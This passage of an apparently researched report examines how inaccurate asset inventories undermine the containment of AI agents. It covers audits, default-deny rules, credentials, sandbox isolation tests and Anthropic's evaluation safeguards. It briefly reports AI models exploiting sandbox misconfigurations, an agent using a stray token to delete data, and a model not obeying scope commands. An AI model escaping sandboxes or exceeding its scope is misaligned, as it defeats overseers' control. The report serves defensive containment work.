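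In *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that tools like NSync act only after the record and the cloud have diverged. They propose CloudWeaver, a layer between agents and the cloud that keeps a shared, live map of resources. It checks each request against the map, holds back those that conflict and updates the map as the work finishes. In a trial on Microsoft's cloud, CloudWeaver completed six operations in 25.6 seconds. Without coordination, the operations took 18.3 seconds, but one failed. Running them one at a time took 33 seconds.

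The trial shows that the layer can prevent agents from interfering with each other. But six operations are far too few to show whether the map would stay accurate for months, especially if engineers sometimes changed the cloud without going through the layer.

### The missing experiment on containment

These experiments measured how well software found faults, repaired records or handled bad data, but not whether an AI agent was better contained as a result. Searches found no experiment that varied the accuracy of an inventory and then tested an agent's containment. The closest was a simulation without an AI agent in *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026). A defender who blocked only the connections seen so far succeeded in 8% of trials after watching one step of a 14-step cycle, 55% after seven steps and 100% after all 14.

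A fairly simple experiment could directly test how missing inventory entries affect AI controls. Researchers could build a test network and give different security teams inventories with 0%, 5% or 20% of the entries removed. Each team would configure the controls from its inventory, and the researchers would count how often the same agent, working on ordinary tasks, reached a system that was supposed to be off limits. They could also remove entries for connections in one trial and for permissions in another, to learn which kind of omission does more damage.

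Injected errors would still be a limitation, as they are for the repair experiments. Researchers can score a repair only if they know the right answer, so they test on drifts that somebody has already identified. A real company's inventory also has omissions that nobody has thought to look for, and a tool that finds 97% of the identified drifts may find far fewer of these omissions.

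## Practices that find or limit inventory errors

An organisation can make its inventory more accurate or make its controls depend on it less. No published experiment seems to have compared the two strategies, so most of the evidence comes from government audits and companies that changed their practices after an incident.

### What the official standards require

NIST publishes the US government's catalogue of security controls. One control, CM-8, reproduced in *CM-8 System Component Inventory*, requires an inventory that accurately reflects the system, includes every component within it and counts none twice. Each organisation decides how often to review its inventory. Tarleton State University's *CM-8*, for example, requires an annual review. The control is still in release 5.2.0 of the catalogue, according to *Configuration Management*, a page from FedRAMP, the programme that approves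 cloud services for US government use.

CM-8 covers hardware, software and firmware. Other controls cover network connections and permissions, so an organisation could satisfy CM-8 completely and still have forgotten network paths and stale permissions.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, publishes a shorter list of controls. In Control 1, CIS tells organisations to inventory, track and correct all devices and servers, including remote ones and those in the cloud. According to the wording quoted in G5 Cybersecurity's *CSC V8 control 1.1*, the inventory should record each asset's owner and department, and whether it is approved to connect to the network. Control 2 applies the same approach to software and aims to let only authorised programs run. CIS's October 2025 policy template is based on version 8.1 of the controls (CIS, 2025).

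CISA's Directive 23-01 requires civilian federal agencies to run automated asset discovery every 7 days and vulnerability scans every 14 days, and generally to upload the scan results within 72 hours. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026) described these requirements as current in May. In June, CISA (2026) issued a directive that updates two others, 19-02 and 22-01. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reported that an industry coalition was still citing Directive 23-01 in October.

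ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026) describes Directive 26-02, which requires agencies to inventory the devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls and routers. A team that wants to block an AI agent's outgoing traffic needs much the same list, because traffic leaves the network through these devices.

With weekly discovery, a new machine goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average and seven at most. If vulnerability scans cover only machines already discovered, the first scan of a new machine could come 21 days after it appears. Weekly discovery suits office computers better than the temporary servers that agents create. A server that exists for two hours has about a 1% chance of being there when weekly discovery runs, so the cloud provider's change log is a better place to look for it.

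### How well agencies comply

CISA does not appear to have published agency-by-agency results for Directive 23-01, but results for similar requirements are poor. The White House budget office told agencies to inventory their networked devices, such as building controls and laboratory equipment, by September 2024. Two years later, 15 of the 22 agencies in GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) had established an inventory, 11 were maintaining it, and 7 were also recording all the required details. Agencies blamed technical constraints, limited resources and competing priorities.

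Compliance was also low for Directive 25-01, which sets security requirements for cloud software. In February 2026, eight months after the deadline, 78 of 102 agencies had not adopted all the mandatory policies (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies comply with its binding directives, including 23-01.

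An organization can also get a good overall security rating despite a poor inventory. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general (EPA OIG) gave the agency the second-highest of five ratings on 30 of 37 measures for 2024, but still found that an inventory was incomplete and inaccurate.

### Discovery from several sources

A discovery system collects lists from sources such as network scans, cloud accounts, login directories and suppliers' bills. It matches entries that describe the same asset and flags any asset missing from the inventory. Staff then decide whether to record or remove each flagged asset. This method mainly finds undocumented services. It can also find a forgotten network path if one of the sources shows it, as a bill for an old broadband line would. It is much less useful for finding stale permissions, because a list of permissions doesn't show whether anyone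 still needs them.

GAO examined how six US departments searched for Chinese-made equipment that the law generally prohibits them from buying. Network scans found connected devices but could miss classified networks and phones that connected only occasionally. Purchase records included unconnected equipment but didn't always show where it was. Physical searches found both connected and unconnected equipment but took a lot of time and staff.

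Most of the departments said their scans covered between 76% and 100% of their network equipment. At 76%, a department with 10,000 devices would leave 2,400 of them unscanned, and scanning more often would not help.

Several sources can also repeat the same false information. An investigation into a company that had sold prohibited cameras under a different name showed the Treasury that it had some of them. Its purchase records and inventory presumably both listed the wrong manufacturer, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

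Discovery also achieves little if nobody acts on it. In 2019, the Defense Department found more than 300 surveillance devices from the restricted manufacturers on its network. Officials discussed what to do in 2021 but took no further action then because they could not agree. A scan of the network's perimeter in December 2025 found three prohibited devices, which the department blocked from external access while it arranged to remove them.

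The Treasury requires its bureaus to automatically detect unauthorised devices, isolate them and disable their network access. This reduces the harm from an omission, because a device missing from the inventory loses its connection. It also gives staff a reason to keep the inventory complete, since an employee whose new laptop can't connect will ask someone to register it.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) cites an estimate that the federal programme supplying discovery and monitoring tools to civilian agencies will cost about $10 billion through 2031, though this pays for much more than inventories. Of the 23 agencies surveyed, 22 said the programme helped reduce their exposure to attack, but 16 reported problems with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices. Three had to correct the programme's data every time they used it for their security reports, and five said it didn't help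 them manage cloud assets at all. These are officials' opinions, so they don't show how many omissions the tools found or missed.

### Named owners

A named owner is a person or team responsible for keeping an inventory entry correct. Owners are most useful for finding stale permissions, because they can say whether a program still needs its access. They can't correct an entry that doesn't exist, but if discovery finds a machine that no team recognises, staff know to investigate it.

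According to Open Security Architecture, an optional addition to CM-8 in NIST's catalogue requires the responsible staff to acknowledge which components belong to their system. A written acknowledgement could have exposed the misunderstanding at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory over who was reading the logs.

Ownership is hardest to settle for equipment that falls between departments. Starks reports that a coalition of security companies and infrastructure operators told CISA that the computers controlling federal buildings are in a "government gray zone" between technology chiefs and facilities managers. The coalition wants each agency to formally put someone in charge of securing these computers.

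Naming owners takes mostly staff time, but the list of owners goes out of date as people leave. An organisation can reduce this by assigning entries to a job rather than a person and by requiring departing staff to hand over their entries before their last day. Owners plausibly prevent many errors, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

### Expiry dates on access

An expiry date ends an account, credential or permission automatically unless someone renews it, so forgotten access stops working. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes optional measures for automatically managing temporary and emergency accounts and for disabling accounts. Firewall exceptions and supplier connections can have expiry dates too, which would close some forgotten network paths.

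Suppose a company grants 40 permissions a month, each needed for three months. If nobody removes any, 960 will still work after two years, and 840 of those will be stale. If each permission expires after six months, only 240 will still work, and 120 of those will be stale. A three-month limit would eliminate stale permissions in this example, but in practice some tasks would overrun and staff would lose access they still needed.

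Expiry can also disable a safeguard. At Equifax, traffic inspection stopped when a digital certificate expired, and the company didn't notice for months. Organisations should therefore warn owners before a credential expires and set an alarm for any monitor that stops working. Requiring renewal won't remove stale permissions if the owner approves every request without reading it.

The evidence for expiry dates is mostly indirect. Few organisations in the earlier surveys had a formal process for retiring agents, and Microsoft introduced time limits for test tenants after an intruder got in through an old one. This evidence shows that people often fail to remove access, but not how much automatic expiry would reduce the harm.

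### Inventories of AI agents

The inventory standards predate widespread use of AI agents and fit them imperfectly. A hundred agents can run on the same software with different permissions, but a software inventory might have only one entry for all of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an agent registry, which would avoid this problem because each agent has its own identity.

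Microsoft's *Review AI agent, model, and app inventory* describes a dashboard that shows an organisation's agents, models and AI applications in one place. Security staff can see each one's activity, security settings and the sensitivity of the data it handles. Microsoft rates the effort as low because staff review only assets that other tools have already discovered, so an agent that those tools missed won't appear. A second Microsoft inventory covers the health and cost of agents built with its Foundry service, and Microsoft advises organisations running many such agents to review both.

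### Blocking outgoing traffic by default

The second strategy is to make an agent's controls work even if the inventory is wrong. Default deny on outgoing traffic lets a machine connect only to listed destinations, so an agent on that machine can't connect directly to an undocumented server that nobody thought to block.

Setting up the rule takes work because every legitimate connection needs an entry, and a program may fail until someone adds one. A team can reduce the disruption by first logging what the rule would block. The log also shows connections that nobody had recorded, although a week of logs could easily miss a job that runs once a month.

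Little published evidence shows how default deny works in practice for AI agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This was part of a security effort that began in April 2026, mostly before the incidents the company disclosed in July. Anthropic also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or to the systems that hold its models, and it retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services. Retiring old configurations helps with both strategies because it reduces what the inventory has to track and what an agent can reach.

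The effort was expensive. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

### Whether default deny makes inventories unnecessary

A rule that lets nothing leave a network without permission does not remove the need for an inventory, because it protects only the exits that someone has listed, as the example of the company with three exits showed. The rule on Anthropic's own clusters could not have prevented the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, because they happened during tests in environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic acknowledges that its security effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

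There is a good case for putting the default-deny rule on each machine that runs an agent, where it stops traffic before it reaches any exit. At the company with three exits, one rule on the agent's machine would have blocked the supplier's connection even though nobody remembered that connection existed. The team still has to know which machines run agents, but that list is much shorter, and they can build the rule into the template for new machines. The rule should be somewhere the agent doesn't have permission to change it, such as in the software that hosts a virtual machine.

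A mistake on one machine also exposes fewer agents than a mistake at an exit. If a company runs agents on 200 machines and leaves one exit open, agents on all 200 may be able to use it. If the rule is missing from two machines, only agents on those two are exposed. But if each run starts on a randomly chosen machine, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 runs will start on one of those two. The company therefore needs to test the machine before each run.

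Default deny on the agent's machine also doesn't control what happens beyond the permitted destinations. In the earlier payroll example, the agent was supposed to contact the reports server, which had the forgotten link to the backup server. A rule on the agent's machine would apply to the permitted traffic to the reports server, but not to traffic from there to the backup server. The team could apply default deny to the reports server as well, but it would then need to know which connections that server legitimately uses.

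An organisation that applies default deny to every machine still needs a full inventory. GAO says that zero trust, which removes automatic trust throughout an organisation, requires a complete understanding of the devices, users and systems involved. Default deny can therefore replace most of the inventory for a sandbox with one or two permitted destinations, but much less of it for an agent that works across many of a company's systems.

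### Short-lived credentials

A short-lived credential stops working after a set time, often an hour or less, and a program requests another when it needs one. Like a data perimeter, this expiry limits what someone can do with a credential the organisation has forgotten.

The case for short-lived credentials rests mainly on incidents they might have prevented. Cloudflare's four overlooked credentials still worked weeks after they were stolen. If they had expired after an hour, they would have been useless by the time the intruder tried them. The token the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file would probably have expired too.

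However, giving a credential a short lifetime does not remove stale permissions. If an agent's service account still has access to payroll, each new credential gives the agent that access again. An hour is also more than enough time for an agent to do damage, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Credentials for agents therefore need narrow permissions as well as short lifetimes.

The system that issues credentials has to be reliable, because programs stop working if they can't renew their credentials. Some older equipment can't request new ones. An organisation could keep permanent keys for that equipment, give each key a named owner, and make sure no agent can read the keys.

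### Testing isolation from inside the sandbox

Isolation tests show whether an agent can reach something, regardless of what the inventory lists. Before a run, a script in the agent's sandbox, with the agent's settings and permissions, tries connections that should fail. This can reveal forgotten network paths and missing firewall rules. It can also reveal undocumented services if the script searches the nearby network instead of trying only known addresses.

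The script should also make one connection that ought to succeed, such as to the AI model itself. If every connection fails, the sandbox may be properly closed, or the script may be broken. Another useful target is a server the organisation owns outside its network. That server will record any test message that gets out, even if the reply never gets back.

As the Kimi K3 case showed, a sandbox can block most websites but not all. If it blocks all but one in a thousand, a script that tries 20 at random has only about a 2% chance of finding an open one. The script should also try likely exceptions, such as code-hosting sites and software download services. Reading the firewall settings can uncover exceptions that the script doesn't try, and running the script can show that the settings are not in force.

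A scripted test takes very little effort to run once someone has written it. The laboratory incidents are good evidence of its value, since such a test could have revealed the open connection before any model started.

### Anthropic's August 2026 measures

In August, Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Several controls it could have used would have worked even if the configuration was wrong. The company paused its cyber evaluations while it added some of them.

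Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow the same practices it follows itself. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can connect only to the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. The model's access credentials should stay outside the sandbox. Testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access, and tell it to stop and report if it gets out. This could reveal openings that a script that checks a fixed list of addresses would miss.

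The model's instructions must specify which targets and actions are within the scope of the test. They should use commands such as "You should not access the internet" rather than claims such as "You do not have internet access". The claim repeats an inventory entry, so it is false if the entry is wrong, while the command still applies if someone has left a connection open. But a command works only if the model obeys it, and Mythos 5 did not always do so in Anthropic's later experiments.

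Testers must also confirm that the exercise has a solution, since models often look for other routes when the intended target is unavailable. During the run, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model goes out of scope. Anthropic built a classifier for its own evaluations. It automatically detects escape attempts and unexpected internet connections, blocks them before they run, then ends the task and alerts a person.

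The monitor still depends on an accurate record of the scope. If testers had defined the scope by company name, a monitor might have accepted an attack on the real website that shared its name with Irregular's fictional company. Defining it by internal network addresses would have avoided that mistake. People can also ignore correct warnings. In separate checks of its training environments, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms.

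Anthropic's review of its own recent evaluations gives some evidence that these precautions are necessary. It found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, although none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Such errors were therefore not limited to Irregular. The precautions were only weeks old when Anthropic described them, too new to show whether they would prevent incidents over a longer period.

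### A pre-deployment check for one agent

The following check is for a hypothetical agent that writes a weekly sales report. The agent can read sales tables through a reports server and save files to one folder. Its sandbox can connect to the AI model. The agent may delete its own old reports if a manager approves. It must not reach the internet or the payroll database.

The team writes down each claim that the agent's safety depends on, then tests it on the live system. It creates dummy files, records and databases for the tests, so that nothing real can be damaged if a control fails.

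| Claim | Live test | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox has no internet access | From inside, try ordinary websites, code-hosting sites and the company's own outside server, using both IPv4 and IPv6. Confirm that the connection to the model works. | Do not start the agent. Block traffic on its machine, find the open exit, add it to the network diagram and repeat the test. |
| The agent has no route to payroll | Try to connect to the payroll database from the sandbox and from the reports server. List every system the reports server can reach, and repeat the test from each. | Remove the unwanted link, or copy the sales tables to a server that has no such link. |
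| The agent's account can read only sales tables | Using that account, try to read a dummy personnel record and change a dummy sales table. | Remove the extra permission. Check whether another program shares the account. |
| The agent can't read anyone else's credentials | Place a dummy key in a file, then run a credential scanner on everything the agent can read. The scanner should find only the dummy key. | Revoke any real credential it finds, since deleting the file would leave other copies working. Find its owner. |
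| Reviewers can see everything the agent does | Carry out a harmless, labelled action with each of the agent's tools and look for all of them in the log. | Connect the missing tool to the log, or remove the tool. |
| Nothing is deleted without approval | Request the deletion of a dummy report and have the manager refuse. Confirm that the file is still there. | Remove the agent's permission to delete files. |
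| The stop button ends all of the agent's work | Start the agent with a sub-agent and a scheduled job, then press the button. Confirm that both have ended and that their credentials no longer work. | Add the missing process to the agent register and connect it to the stop button. |
| The company can recover the sales data | Restore a recent backup to a spare machine. Try to delete a dummy backup with the agent's account. | Keep backups under a separate account that the agent can't use. |

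The payroll test shows why the team has to look beyond the agent's own machine. Both direct attempts fail, as expected from the inventory. But the list of systems that the reports server can reach includes the backup server, which can reach payroll. The inventory doesn't include the link between the reports server and the backup server. The team traces that link to last spring's data move, confirms with the engineer that nobody needs it, removes it and revokes the saved password. It then repeats the test before letting the agent start.

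The internet test is quick and should run before every weekly report. The permission and credential tests can run automatically on the same schedule. The team should repeat the whole check whenever someone changes the agent's tools, its account or the reports server. It should also repeat the check at a fixed interval, such as monthly, because it may not hear about every change.

Some failures require changes beyond this agent. If the scanner finds a working credential in a shared folder, any other agent or employee with access to that folder could have used it. The credential's owner should check the logs for past use before the team treats the problem as solved.
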